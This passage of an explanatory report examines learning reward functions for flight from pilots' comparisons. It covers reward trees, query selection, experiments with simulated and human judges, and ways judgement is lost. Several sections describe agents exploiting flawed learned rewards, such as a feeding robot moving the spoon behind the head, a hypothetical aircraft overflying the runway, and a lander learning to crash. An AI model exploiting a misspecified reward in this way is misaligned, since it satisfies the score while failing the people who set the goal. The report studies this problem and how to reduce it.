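The tree can also explain the score of a whole flight. In flight 191, the reward rises over the first 16 steps as the pursuer closes to between 43.3 and 73 units, then drops sharply when the pursuer descends below an altitude of 50. The flight passes through only four leaves, so the explanation fits in a few lines of text that could show a trainee what went wrong and when.

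### Which flights should the judge compare?

Bewley and colleagues think the program may have missed the ideal distance because too few comparisons depended on it. They chose the earlier flight in each pair at random, and suggest that choosing pairs more carefully could help. Random choice is simple and covers all kinds of flying, but the judge ends up comparing many pairs whose outcome is already obvious.

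Bewley and Lecue's earlier program chose pairs *optimistically*, favouring flights that might be very good given the uncertainty in their scores. It added two standard deviations to each flight's estimated score. A flight with an estimate of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 would count as 14, while one with an estimate of 9 and a standard deviation of 4 would count as 17. The program would be more likely to choose the second for comparison, despite its lower estimate.

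Optimistic choice tends to show the judge flights that the tree has overrated, so the judge can correct the error before the agent learns to exploit it. It also collects more comparisons between good and very good flights, which the program probably needed to distinguish a distance of 20 from 40. However, it collects fewer comparisons involving poor flights, so the resulting tree may be less reliable for marking beginners.

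A third approach is to train several reward models on the same answers and then ask the judge about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If three of five models predict that the judge will prefer flight A and two predict flight B, the answer will show which models are wrong about that pair, whereas it will probably add little information if all five predict A.

The evidence for this is mixed. Christiano and colleagues used it but called it a crude approximation, and found that it worsened performance in some tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it because it had reliably produced the best agents in an earlier comparison of methods. *S-EPOA* (2024) argues mathematically that it can fail with people because it tends to select pairs with similar returns, which often look so alike that a judge can't tell them apart.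 A pilot may therefore have to guess when answering the questions that are most informative in theory.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) presents a pair to the judge only when the models' disagreement passes a set threshold, so the judge doesn't have to answer obvious questions. Merk and colleagues use disagreement to guide the drone towards manoeuvres whose reward is uncertain, which gives the judge something new to compare.

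Newer trees are designed to help choose which questions to ask. *DT-PBO* (2025) grows a readable tree directly from comparisons, without first estimating a score for each item. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example from an artificial mathematical test problem, in which three candidate solutions have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on one measure. The comparisons rank the solution at 0.4 best and the one at 0.8 worst. The program splits first at 0.6, which separates the worst solution from the others, and then at 0.3, so the best leaf runs from 0.3 to 0.6. It then calculates which leaves would be most informative to compare and picks examples from them at random.

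For pilots, this would mean choosing a pair to test a particular rule, which an engineer could read before asking the question. But if the program only compared different leaves, it could miss distinctions within a leaf, such as the difference between 20 and 40 units.

### Trees and their alternatives

The simplest alternative to a tree is a *linear reward*, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A pilot can read the weights, but the formula can express very little. If distance is a feature, a linear reward can make closer always better or always worse, but it can't make 20 the best distance. Engineers can add "difference from 20" as a feature, but only if they already know that 20 is the best distance.

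A tree can learn such limits and combine them, for example by penalising steep banks only near the ground. It handles gradual changes badly, because the reward is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundary. A tree needs nine leaves to match the chase's distance penalty to within 5 points for distances from 0 to 100, and 45 if it must also distinguish five levels of pointing error at every distance. This may be why Bewley and colleagues' trees lagged furthest behind neural networks on the formation task, whose hand-written reward was linear.

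A neural network can represent both sharp limits and gradual changes, but a pilot cannot interpret its thousands of weights. The pilot can only check whether its scores for example flights look right.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tested a compromise called a *differentiable decision tree*, in which each question sends a moment partly left and partly right. If a moment goes 70% to a leaf worth 1 and 30% to a leaf worth 0.2, its reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The reward changes smoothly as the questions change, so a program can fit the whole tree to the preferences at once, without separate steps for estimating scores, growing the tree and pruning it.

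Kalra and Brown used a standard exercise, in which a cart balances a pole, to show why a readable reward is useful. The simulated judge was set to prefer an upright pole and a cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The recordings came from random movements, so the pole usually fell long before the cart had gone that far. The resulting tree was based almost entirely on the pole's angle, and before training an agent, the researchers could see that the limit on the cart's position was missing.

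The flaw didn't show in ordinary tests. When the cart started near the centre, agents trained on the tree's single most likely leaf got a perfect score of 200. When it started at the edge of the track, they averaged 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same preferences had the same flaw, but the researchers had to train and test an agent to discover it. A reward for flying could have a similar flaw if none of the recorded flights came near a limit that pilots care about.

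A smooth reward blends every leaf, so nobody can trace it to a short list of answers. Using only the most likely leaf makes the reward traceable again, but it often produced worse agents in the Atari games that Kalra and Brown tested. They also found deeper trees hard to interpret.

Kalra and Brown criticise Bewley and colleagues' method for depending on hand-made features and for regrowing the tree at every update. The first criticism matters a great deal for raw video, which has no obvious features to ask about, but less for flight data, where features such as altitude and bank already have names. Each question in a differentiable tree can combine all the features in a weighted sum, and a pilot would find a sum of 30 weighted quantities harder to agree or disagree with than "altitude below 50".

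| Reward function | What it can express | What a pilot could check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A fixed weight for each feature | Each weight |
| Reward tree | Limits and combinations of limits, with gradual changes only in steps | Each rule, and the comparisons behind each leaf |
| Differentiable decision tree | Limits and gradual changes, with many features in one question | The rules of a small tree with few features |
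| Neural network | Almost any pattern | Only its scores for example flights |

The right-hand column describes what a pilot could check in principle. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists thorough evaluations with users as future work. A tree with 17 leaves is short enough to read, but a pilot might still not notice that a rule is missing.

Another option is to build the reward from concepts that people already use. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a model that first estimates qualities of a written answer, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then bases the reward on them. People label some of these qualities directly, and an algorithm selects which labels to collect. A version for flying might use "smoothness" and "positioning", which would mean more to an instructor than a list of thresholds. But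 pilots would have to label flights for each quality, and the model would miss any part of their judgement that has no name.

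## What have the experiments shown, and whose judgement did they use?

No published study appears to have learned a reward function from qualified pilots' comparisons of flights. In the fast-jet study by Bewley and colleagues, a program, not a pilot, made every comparison. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, also used a program instead of experts. Two other studies used human judgement: Bewley and Lecue surveyed 62 people about simple simulations, and Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, had one person compare drone manoeuvres.

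| What the judge compared | Who judged | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-jet flights in a simulator | A program | 1,000 in each main run |
| Simulated landings by air taxis | A program | About 40 before the estimate settled |
| Four simple simulations | A program, 62 survey participants, and one person working alone | 600 to 620 per task |
| Drone aerobatics | A program, then one person | 1,000 in each run |

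### Programs judging fast jets

The jet study included two tasks besides the chase. In the *follow* task, the other jet flies straight and level, opposite to the agent's initial heading, so the agent has to turn round, join it and stay with it. In the *land* task, the agent starts at a random altitude, pitch, roll and sideways offset, and has up to 25 steps to fly a safe approach to a runway.

Bewley and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons per run. They tested three kinds of learned reward: a neural network, the reward tree, and a tree grown by Bewley and Lecue's older method.

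They measured success with the *regret ratio*:

regret ratio = (A − B) / (A − C)

- A is the average return of an agent that uses the judge's own formula as its reward.
- B is the average return of an agent that uses the learned reward.
- C is the average return of random flying.

A, B and C are all returns under the judge's formula. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward worked as well as the formula, and a ratio of 1 means that the agent flew no better than at random. A negative ratio means that the learned reward led to better flying than the formula did. If A were −300, B −380 and C −2,300, the ratio would be 80/2,000, or 0.04.

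The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets:

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Older reward tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The neural networks lost almost nothing by learning from comparisons, and the reward trees lost between 4% and 12% of the possible improvement over random flying. That is a modest loss for a reward that people can read, though it looks small because random flying is a very low standard. In the imagined example, a ratio of 0.05 would be a loss of 100 points, as much as the chase formula deducts for a whole step below the altitude floor.

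The networks' advantage was largest on the follow task and smaller on the other two, whose formulas contain sudden jumps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may match the networks as the judge's standard becomes more complex, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

On the follow and land tasks, the trees predicted the judge's choices more accurately than the networks did, but the agents trained on the trees flew worse. A tree can get most comparisons right and still give poor guidance in the situations an agent needs to learn about. This is a problem for testing the method with pilots, because nobody knows a pilot's true reward function. Researchers therefore can't calculate a regret ratio and would probably rely on how well the model predicts the pilot's choices.

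The researchers also looked at 500 flights by the agent from the most successful run of each kind. With the reward tree, the chasing agent went below the altitude floor in only eight flights (1.6%), though that rate would be unacceptable in real jets. In the follow task, the agent made a single banked turn and then levelled out, much as the agent with the judge's formula did, but slightly earlier. Its landings descended gradually with the nose close to level, though its bank angle varied more. With the older kind of tree, the agent sometimes never reached the jet it was meant to follow.

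The researchers found no major drop in performance when they cut either the comparisons or the flights to a quarter of the original number. Performance also stayed fairly steady until the judge gave the wrong answer about 20% of the time. The method still worked with a judge that gave less weight to the early part of each flight.

### A program standing in for an expert on air taxis

Engineers test collision-avoidance systems in simulated encounters between aircraft, so they need models of how aircraft typically fly. One model of crewed aircraft came from nine months of radar data containing almost 400,000 encounters. In 2019, no comparable data existed for air taxis, small aircraft meant to carry passengers around cities, so Katz and colleagues proposed building a model from an expert's sense of what looks realistic.

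In each comparison, the expert would see two sets of landings from the same starting points and choose the more realistic set. Realistic landings may be mediocre, so this choice doesn't show which set is better. The program would then adjust the penalties for acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, and speed close to the ground. The researchers fixed the other parts of the reward themselves, including a large bonus for landing, so that experts would not waste time on flights that never landed.

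No expert took part in the reported tests. Katz and colleagues chose a set of weights for the three penalties, hid it from the learning program, and used it to answer the comparisons. The program's estimates settled close to the hidden weights after about 40 answers. The researchers estimated that an expert would need roughly 15 minutes to give 40 answers, mostly because the computer took up to 15 seconds to prepare each pair.

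They checked the estimates by *cosine similarity*, which equals 1 when two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportions. For example, if the true weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an estimate of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would score 0.97. Equal weights would score 0.94 without any learning, so only a score very close to 1 is good evidence of learning. The measure also doesn't test whether the landings look realistic to an expert.

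The researchers then made the program give wrong answers at random. Making 10% of the answers wrong barely affected learning. At 20%, the learned weights took longer to approach the true ones but were still close after about 40 comparisons. At 30%, they no longer approached the true weights.

Both studies found a limit of around 20% despite simulating errors differently, which is encouraging. The jet judge made most of its mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The air-taxi judge was as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one, which Katz and colleagues consider harsher than real human error. However, both studies drew errors at random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If a pilot consistently overrates landings that look dramatic, extra comparisons would only make the program more confident in the wrong reward.

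### What a simulated judge can show

A simulated judge makes large experiments practical. The main jet experiments needed 90,000 answers across three tasks, three kinds of reward and ten runs of each. A pilot watching each pair side by side for 20 seconds would need 500 hours to give that many. Because the simulated judge follows a known formula, researchers can also measure exactly how much of it the learned reward missed, such as the ideal distance of 20 units in the chase. If a method fails even when the answers are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, there is little reason to try it on pilots.

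Success with such a judge is harder to interpret because the judge's standard in the chase is a one-line formula, with nothing tacit about it. The formula uses only features that are also available to the learning program, and it adds up rewards from separate moments, which matches an assumption built into the program. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons carry enough information to reconstruct a rule of this kind, but it can't show that a pilot's judgement follows such a rule.

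A defender of the method could reply that a consistent pilot also follows some rule, even if nobody can state it, and that a neural network or a large enough tree can approximate very complicated rules. This is reasonable if the pilot's verdict depends only on what the recording contains and on each moment taken separately. But if a pilot admires how an early mistake led to a graceful recovery, a reward that scores each moment separately would miss that unless the features included something about what had happened before.

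Researchers can measure how much using simulated judges overstates a method's performance by having people judge the same recordings. Bewley and Lecue did this, though not with aircraft.

### Ordinary people judging simple simulations

The recordings came from agents learning four tasks, using the standard reward supplied with each. Either a program or the 62 survey participants then gave between 600 and 620 answers per task, which takes a person about an hour in total. The participants averaged roughly ten answers each per task. They never saw the standard reward and had to rely on their own understanding of each task. The researchers then trained new agents on the learned reward trees and scored them on the standard rewards.

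| Task | Result with the program's answers | Result with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum upright | As good as training on the standard reward | Slightly worse than with the program |
| Land a spacecraft gently | Slightly worse than the standard reward | Slightly worse than with the program |
| Cross a maze to reach food, avoiding lava | Slightly worse than the standard reward | Crossed most of the maze but stopped before the food |
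| Drive a robot car to a goal | As good as the standard reward | Sometimes reached the goal and sometimes didn't head for it |

The program's answers worked on all four tasks, but people's answers worked on only two. This is the most direct evidence available that success with a simulated judge may not carry over to people. The difference is especially striking for the robot car, where the program's answers had produced an agent as good as one trained on the standard reward.

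Differences in taste don't explain all the failures. People might reasonably prefer a different landing style from the one the standard reward favours, but anyone would agree that an agent sent to fetch food should reach it. Bewley and Lecue blame causal confusion, as when the tree rewarded the car for facing away from its goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the program's answers about the same recordings led to good agents. People may have answered less consistently than the program, or the 62 participants, whose answers the researchers pooled, may have applied different standards.

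The participants also ranked the four tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the two they ranked easiest were the two that succeeded. A random ranking would produce this result one time in six, so it could easily be luck. Still, asking judges how hard they found the comparisons takes little effort, and researchers working with pilots could use the answers as an early warning that a task may fail.

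Expertise made little difference in the pendulum task, the only one for which the researchers describe its effect. People with and without experience of reinforcement learning mostly chose the recording that also scored higher under the standard reward, though the experienced group's answers varied somewhat less. Almost anyone can see that an upright pendulum is right, but judging a jet's handling presumably takes more experience, so this result is a poor guide to how well non-pilots could stand in for pilots.

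The trees learned from people's answers, in the survey or later, used only the state of the simulation, such as a position or speed, and not the agent's control inputs. People watching a video mostly notice where the vehicle goes. Pilots might care more about how someone works the controls, as engineers do when they penalise abrupt commands in hand-written rewards, but no experiment has tested this.

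In another experiment, one person compared attempts while an agent was still learning. This was the experiment where the spacecraft learned to crash after Bewley and Lecue stopped updating the reward too early. They also used this method in the maze, where the agent sometimes stopped just short of the food because the area with the highest reward was too big.

In both cases, the agent quickly got high scores on the learned reward, but its score on the standard reward gradually fell after the updates stopped. Anyone who watched only the learned score would have thought training was going well. When the person spread the same number of answers over more attempts, both agents performed almost as well as one trained directly on the standard reward.

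### One person judging drone aerobatics

Of the four studies, only the one by Merk and colleagues flew a real aircraft with an agent that had learned from a person's comparisons. The main manoeuvre was the powerloop, in which a small four-rotor drone flies repeatedly around a vertical circle. The team first wrote a reward by hand that favoured speed around the circle, up to a limit, and penalised sideways drift out of the loop and rapid fluctuations in the commands.

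The study's main figures, 88.4% and 55.2%, come from simulated judges that used this hand-written reward. The study uses them to compare the team's own method, REC, with an existing one, Preference PPO. Both methods learned from 1,000 simulated preferences. REC estimates how uncertain the learned reward is, encourages the drone to explore where that uncertainty is highest, and regularly restarts the least accurate of its five neural networks.

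| What the agent learned from | Average score on the hand-written reward | Standard deviation across three runs |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-written reward itself | 432 | 191 |
| Simulated preferences, with REC | 382 | 81 |
| Simulated preferences, with Preference PPO | 239 | 158 |

REC achieved 88.4% of the score of the agent trained on the hand-written reward, and Preference PPO achieved 55.2%. These percentages measure how well each method recovered the reward formula from a program's answers, not how well the drone learned what a person wanted.

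The results are also uncertain. The difference between the two methods is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. When the team added REC's features one at a time, the first two together lowered the average to 154, and the third raised it to 382. Swings like this are common when an agent either discovers the whole manoeuvre or gets stuck, and Merk and colleagues report that many agents never got past an initial half-flip.

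The team then replaced the program with a person, whom they don't describe as a pilot. The person watched 1,064 pairs of clips, each lasting 1.25 seconds, and gave 1,000 usable labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The person also chose which saved version of the agent to fly, because there was no true score to rank them.

The chosen agent flew continuous powerloops on a real drone weighing 220 grams. The team then used a person's comparisons to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they wrote no reward, and the drone flew that too. Someone can therefore use comparisons to teach a real drone a manoeuvre that they recognise but haven't defined in a formula. However, agents trained with the hand-written reward and the simulated preferences could also fly the powerloop on the real drone. The team doesn't report asking anyone to compare the loops without knowing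 which agent had flown them, so we can't tell from the study whether the person's preferences led to a better powerloop.

### What does 60.7% agreement mean?

The team also found that the hand-written reward agreed with the person on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, leaving out the 76 ties. Guessing would give about 50%.

In a revised version of the paper, Merk and colleagues attribute the low figure to the limits of the hand-written reward rather than to poor labelling. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, including its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to express in a formula that scores separate moments. They also argue that the labels were informative because the agent trained on them learned the powerloop.

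This is plausible, but one person who never judged the same pair twice can't confirm it. Suppose the person has a settled view of every pair but gives the opposite answer by mistake at some fixed rate, whether or not the reward agrees with that view. Each row of this table would then produce 60.7% agreement:

| Rate of mistakes | How often the reward matches the person's settled view | How often the person would repeat the same answer |
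|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 100% |
| 10% | 63% | 82% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 77% | 58% |
| 39% | 100% | 52% |

The rows range from a perfectly consistent person and a poor reward to a perfect reward and a person who answers almost at random. The last row is hard to believe, because such noisy labels would probably not have taught the drone to loop. But the middle rows are all possible, and they imply quite different things about the hand-written reward. Having the person judge a hundred pairs a second time would have been enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 30% one.

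The person may well have made a fair number of mistakes. The clips were very short, and the program chose some of the pairs because its five networks disagreed about them. Such pairs are often close, so the person may make more mistakes on them, and the agreement may be lower than for pairs chosen at random.

The disagreement could also arise when only one person's goals are involved. An engineer could write a reward formula, watch the clips and disagree with how the formula rates many of them, because it's hard to foresee everything that will matter. That would be a good argument for learning from preferences. Merk and colleagues call for studies with several annotators to measure how consistent such judgements are.

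### How close has research come to pilots?

Pilots have contributed to related work in other ways. Test pilots flew example manoeuvres for the team at Turkish Aerospace, and professional pilots chose between airports in the survey on emergency diversions. Katz and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which researchers learned experts' preferences while developing ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. Those experts weighed safety against unnecessary alerts, so their preferences concerned the design of a warning system rather than how well someone flew.

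In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) took the air-taxi approach from aviation to a driving scenario. They had a neural network learn an extra feature from people's comparisons, to capture what the hand-written features had missed. This feature improved predictions, and the results differed for each user. If pilots differ as much, a reward learned from one pilot could be a poor guide to another's judgement.

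Bewley and colleagues say they used programs because collecting preferences from real pilots and aviation experts would be costly and logistically complex, and they list a study with real experts as future work. Cost is a good reason not to ask pilots for 90,000 answers, but a first study could be much smaller. The jet experiments still worked with 250 comparisons per run, and a pilot could watch that many pairs of 20-second chases, side by side, in under an hour and a half.

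## What is lost between a pilot's judgement and a recorded preference?

When a pilot compares two landings, the program receives only the pilot's choice. Some of what the pilot knows is lost both before and after that answer.

Imagine two landings in the same gusty wind. In the first, the aircraft drifts off the centreline and its speed falls towards stall speed, but a lucky gust pushes it back into line just before a soft touchdown. In the second, the pilot corrects the drift early, holds the speed and touches down rather firmly. An instructor sitting in both cockpits would probably say the second landing was better flown. An instructor watching recordings might not prefer it, and even if they do, the reward function may not reflect their reason.

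### What a recording leaves out

In the cockpit, the instructor would have felt the aircraft sink and the controls go slack as the speed fell. A replay doesn't convey either sensation or show the pilot's workload. G-force is also hard to judge from a picture. In a level turn, banking 60 degrees doubles a pilot's apparent weight and banking 75 degrees nearly quadruples it, but on a screen the two differ by only 15 degrees of tilt.

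In Merk and colleagues' drone study, a person watching the manoeuvres could judge the shape and smoothness of the path but couldn't see angular velocity, thrust commands or energy use. The team warns that an agent trained on such answers may look impressive while controlling the aircraft poorly. They also note that the same manoeuvre can look better or worse depending on the camera angle and how the simulator draws it. They don't report measuring either effect, for example by showing one manoeuvre from two angles and counting how often the answer changed.

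The drone's reward model received the angular velocity and thrust commands at every moment, so it could base reward on quantities the person never saw. Bewley and colleagues' mathematics assumes that the judge observes each flight as the same 30 features the program uses. That was true of their simulated judge, but a pilot would see a picture of the flight instead of those features.

Merk and colleagues suggest showing several camera views and displaying control measurements beside the video. A g-meter on the screen would show pilots the g-force but would not let them feel it. Workload is harder to restore. Researchers could ask a human pilot for a rating straight after the recorded landing, but an agent has no workload to record, so the judge has to imagine how demanding the same flying would be for a human.

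### Faults the judge doesn't notice

Even if the recording includes an airspeed readout, an instructor who is watching the centreline may never look at it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses what limited attention does to a learned reward. In this model, the chance that a judge prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + a × Δ)))

- Δ is how much better A is by the standard the judge would apply after taking in everything relevant.
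- *a* is the attention multiplier. It is zero if the judge misses the difference completely, and rises as the difference becomes easier to detect.
- *d* is the default, meaning any pull towards one option that doesn't depend on its quality, such as the order of the recordings or how striking one of them looks.

If *d* is zero and *a* is the same for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If attention varies from pair to pair, a comparison can be difficult for two reasons. With *a* = 1 and a small gap of 0.3, the judge picks the better landing 57% of the time, the same as with *a* = 0.1 and a large gap of 3. A program can't determine from the answers alone whether the landings are nearly equal or the judge is missing something important.

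Two landings might differ only in speed, one safe and the other dangerously slow. If the instructor never checks the airspeed, *a* is zero, and with no default the choice is random. A thousand comparisons would split roughly 500 to 500, and the program would give both landings about the same score. The learned reward would contain no penalty for flying too slowly, so an agent trained on it would not be trained to avoid it. If the slow landing also looked calmer, with a default of 0.5 in its favour, the instructor would choose it 62% of the time, and the program could learn to reward flying too slowly.

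Extra answers help only if the judge is paying some attention. Xing proves a lower limit on how many answers it takes to identify the better of two flights. For a gap of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 4 answers when *a* = 1 and 325 when *a* = 0.1.

Xing's main result is that uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the judge favours the better flight in every pair. In this example, landing A is truly the best and C the worst:

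| Pair | True gap | Attention | Chance of choosing the better landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

If the judge compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest because its advantage over C was easy to see. A's advantage over C was twice as large, but the judge often missed it.

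Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. The votes contained more circular patterns than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores could fully account for them. But the misfit was tiny, and pooling voters with different tastes could also have caused it.

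Xing also used data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times helped indicate the size of the difference, which a single choice didn't. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, although they may have looked at it longer because they were already inclined to choose it.

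Recording pilots' response times and eye movements would therefore be worthwhile, and it would give them no extra work. Eye tracking could show that an instructor never looked at the airspeed. Response times might not reveal this, because the bars were always in plain view and the data can't show how people respond to a fault they haven't noticed. A more direct remedy is to have a program flag unusual readings, such as a low speed, and replay that part before the pilot answers.

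### Better result or better decisions?

An instructor who notices everything may still be unsure what the question means. The lucky landing had the softer touchdown, and the careful one had the better flying. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the flight with the higher return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people often judge by *regret*, which measures how far a flight fell short of the best possible decisions. When chance plays no part, it is:

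regret = best return possible from the start − (return during the clip + best return possible from the end)

Their illustration has one car speeding towards a brick wall and another escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher return, because it hasn't hit anything yet. An aircraft version with invented numbers works the same way:

| Clip | Best possible from the start | Return during the clip | Best possible from the end | Regret |
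|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet entering a dive near the ground | −10 | −2 | −60 | 52 |
| Jet pulling out of a dive | −60 | −20 | −40 | 0 |

Judging by regret instead of return changes the preference from the jet entering the dive to the jet pulling out. When chance affects the outcome, the regret model compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action, so a pilot gets no credit for a helpful gust.

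The two models agree if chance plays no part and both flights start in the same situation and continue to the end of the task. The jet study's landings don't meet these conditions because their starting positions are random. A pilot might prefer a mediocre landing from a terrible starting position to a tidy one from an easy position. A program that assumes preferences follow return would then treat the mediocre landing as the better kind to produce. Short clips that stop mid-manoeuvre, like those in the drone study, leave even more room for the models to differ.

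Knox and colleagues tested the models on people playing a simple delivery game. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually a point or two per move. Participants learned these values, practised driving, and then compared pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

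The regret model predicted people's choices better, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for return and 0.69 for guessing. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made, so neither model predicted individual answers well. But when the difference in return was held constant, people still tended to favour the route that improved the van's position more.

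The team then learned rewards from the preferences. With 181 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91, the regret model succeeded more often. This would matter for pilots, because it is hard to collect many answers from them.

The game can't show which model suits pilots. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best available decision, and Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise. An instructor's judgements of an approach should therefore fit the model better than a novice's. But to use regret, the program must estimate the best possible flying under each reward function it considers, which takes more computing.

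Choosing the wrong model also changes what the learned numbers mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people judge by regret but the program is built on a model of return, it learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and that number is used as the reward. A trainee who saw a low number in a reward tree would think the aircraft had been in a bad position, when it meant that the pilot had made a poor decision.

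### Teaching judges to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed each route's return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one or the other, or changed the question.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards return | Shift towards regret |
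|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then judging the same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to judge by return, and which reflected better decision-making to encourage them to judge by regret. In a version of the game with random events, a wording meant to promote a third model shifted answers towards regret instead.

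Pilots can't be shown the numbers, because nobody knows a pilot's reward function in advance. Training is possible, but people who had learned to calculate regret in one game didn't do so in the next, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the effort had tired them. Closer agreement with the model didn't guarantee a better reward. People trained to judge by return did so more consistently, but the reward learned from their answers performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to return-based preferences, which can leave the reward undetermined.

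Rewording the question takes almost no effort. "Which landing was better flown?" is about decisions, while "Which landing turned out better?" is about results. For training an agent or marking students, the first seems closer to what instructors mean by good handling, and it calls for a program that assumes preferences reflect regret.

### The limits of 30 features

Once the instructor has chosen the careful landing, the program has to explain the choice using a list of features. Bewley and colleagues wanted the list to be expressive enough for all three tasks without giving the program too much guidance. A pilot's reasons, unlike the simulated judges' formulas, may involve quantities that aren't on the list.

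The list includes airspeed, g-force, thrust, and the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centreline. It doesn't include stick force, workload or wind. The distance from the centreline shrinks whether the pilot or a gust corrects the drift, so the program would have to infer which one did from clues such as roll. The recordings also have only about one step per second. Features such as roll rate measure the change from one step to the next, so a quick wobble that starts and finishes between steps barely affects them, though a pilot watching smooth video would see it at once.

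When a pilot strongly prefers one of two flights that the program scores as equal, engineers could find missing features by asking what the pilot noticed. The engineers would also have to record flights much more often than once a second to capture fast control movements.

### When quality depends on what came before

Some standards concern the order of events. An instructor may hold that a soft touchdown earns no credit if the aircraft was unstable at 500 feet, because the pilot should have abandoned the landing. A reward that scores each moment separately can't represent this rule, because it gives the touchdown the same score whether or not the approach was stable.

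*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) handles this by giving the reward function a memory. At each step, the program updates the memory from what has just happened, and the reward depends on the memory as well as the current moment. For the landing, the memory would only need to record whether the approach had been stable.

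They tested the idea on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent gets no reward for reaching treasure unless it has already collected a key, but the program sees only the agent's position. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. Neural networks with a memory accurately recovered the hidden information and the rewards. Agents that used these networks performed as well as agents given the true information, and sometimes better. However, the labels were numerical scores that a formula gave to each whole attempt, not choices between two attempts.

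The memory could also represent the judge's biases. Early and colleagues mention anchoring, in which a first impression influences later ones, and the bias towards intense and final moments, which Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce by looping their videos. If pilots' answers depend heavily on the last few seconds, the ending may matter most, or the pilots may remember it best. A network that fits the answers would reproduce the pattern in either case. To correct a memory bias, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the answers change when pilots watch the recordings again.

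When instructors can state a rule, such as the one about unstable approaches, engineers could add "was stable at 500 feet" as a feature. A reward tree could then use the rule and remain readable.

### Rewarding what merely accompanies good flying

Each added feature increases the risk that the program will find a coincidental pattern in the preferences. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They gave the program 52,326 simulated preferences per task and every feature it needed to work out the true reward.

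| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success of agent trained on the learned reward | Success of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for moving the spoon further back fitted the preferences almost as well as a reward for moving it closer to the mouth. The trained agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and the learned reward scored this more than twice as highly as feeding the person properly.

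A landing reward could go wrong in the same way. If the aircraft is short of the runway in almost every recording, a reward that always increases with distance flown would fit the pilots' answers, and an agent could score higher by flying past the runway than by landing on it. The model would still predict pilots' choices between ordinary landings well, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal the flaw.

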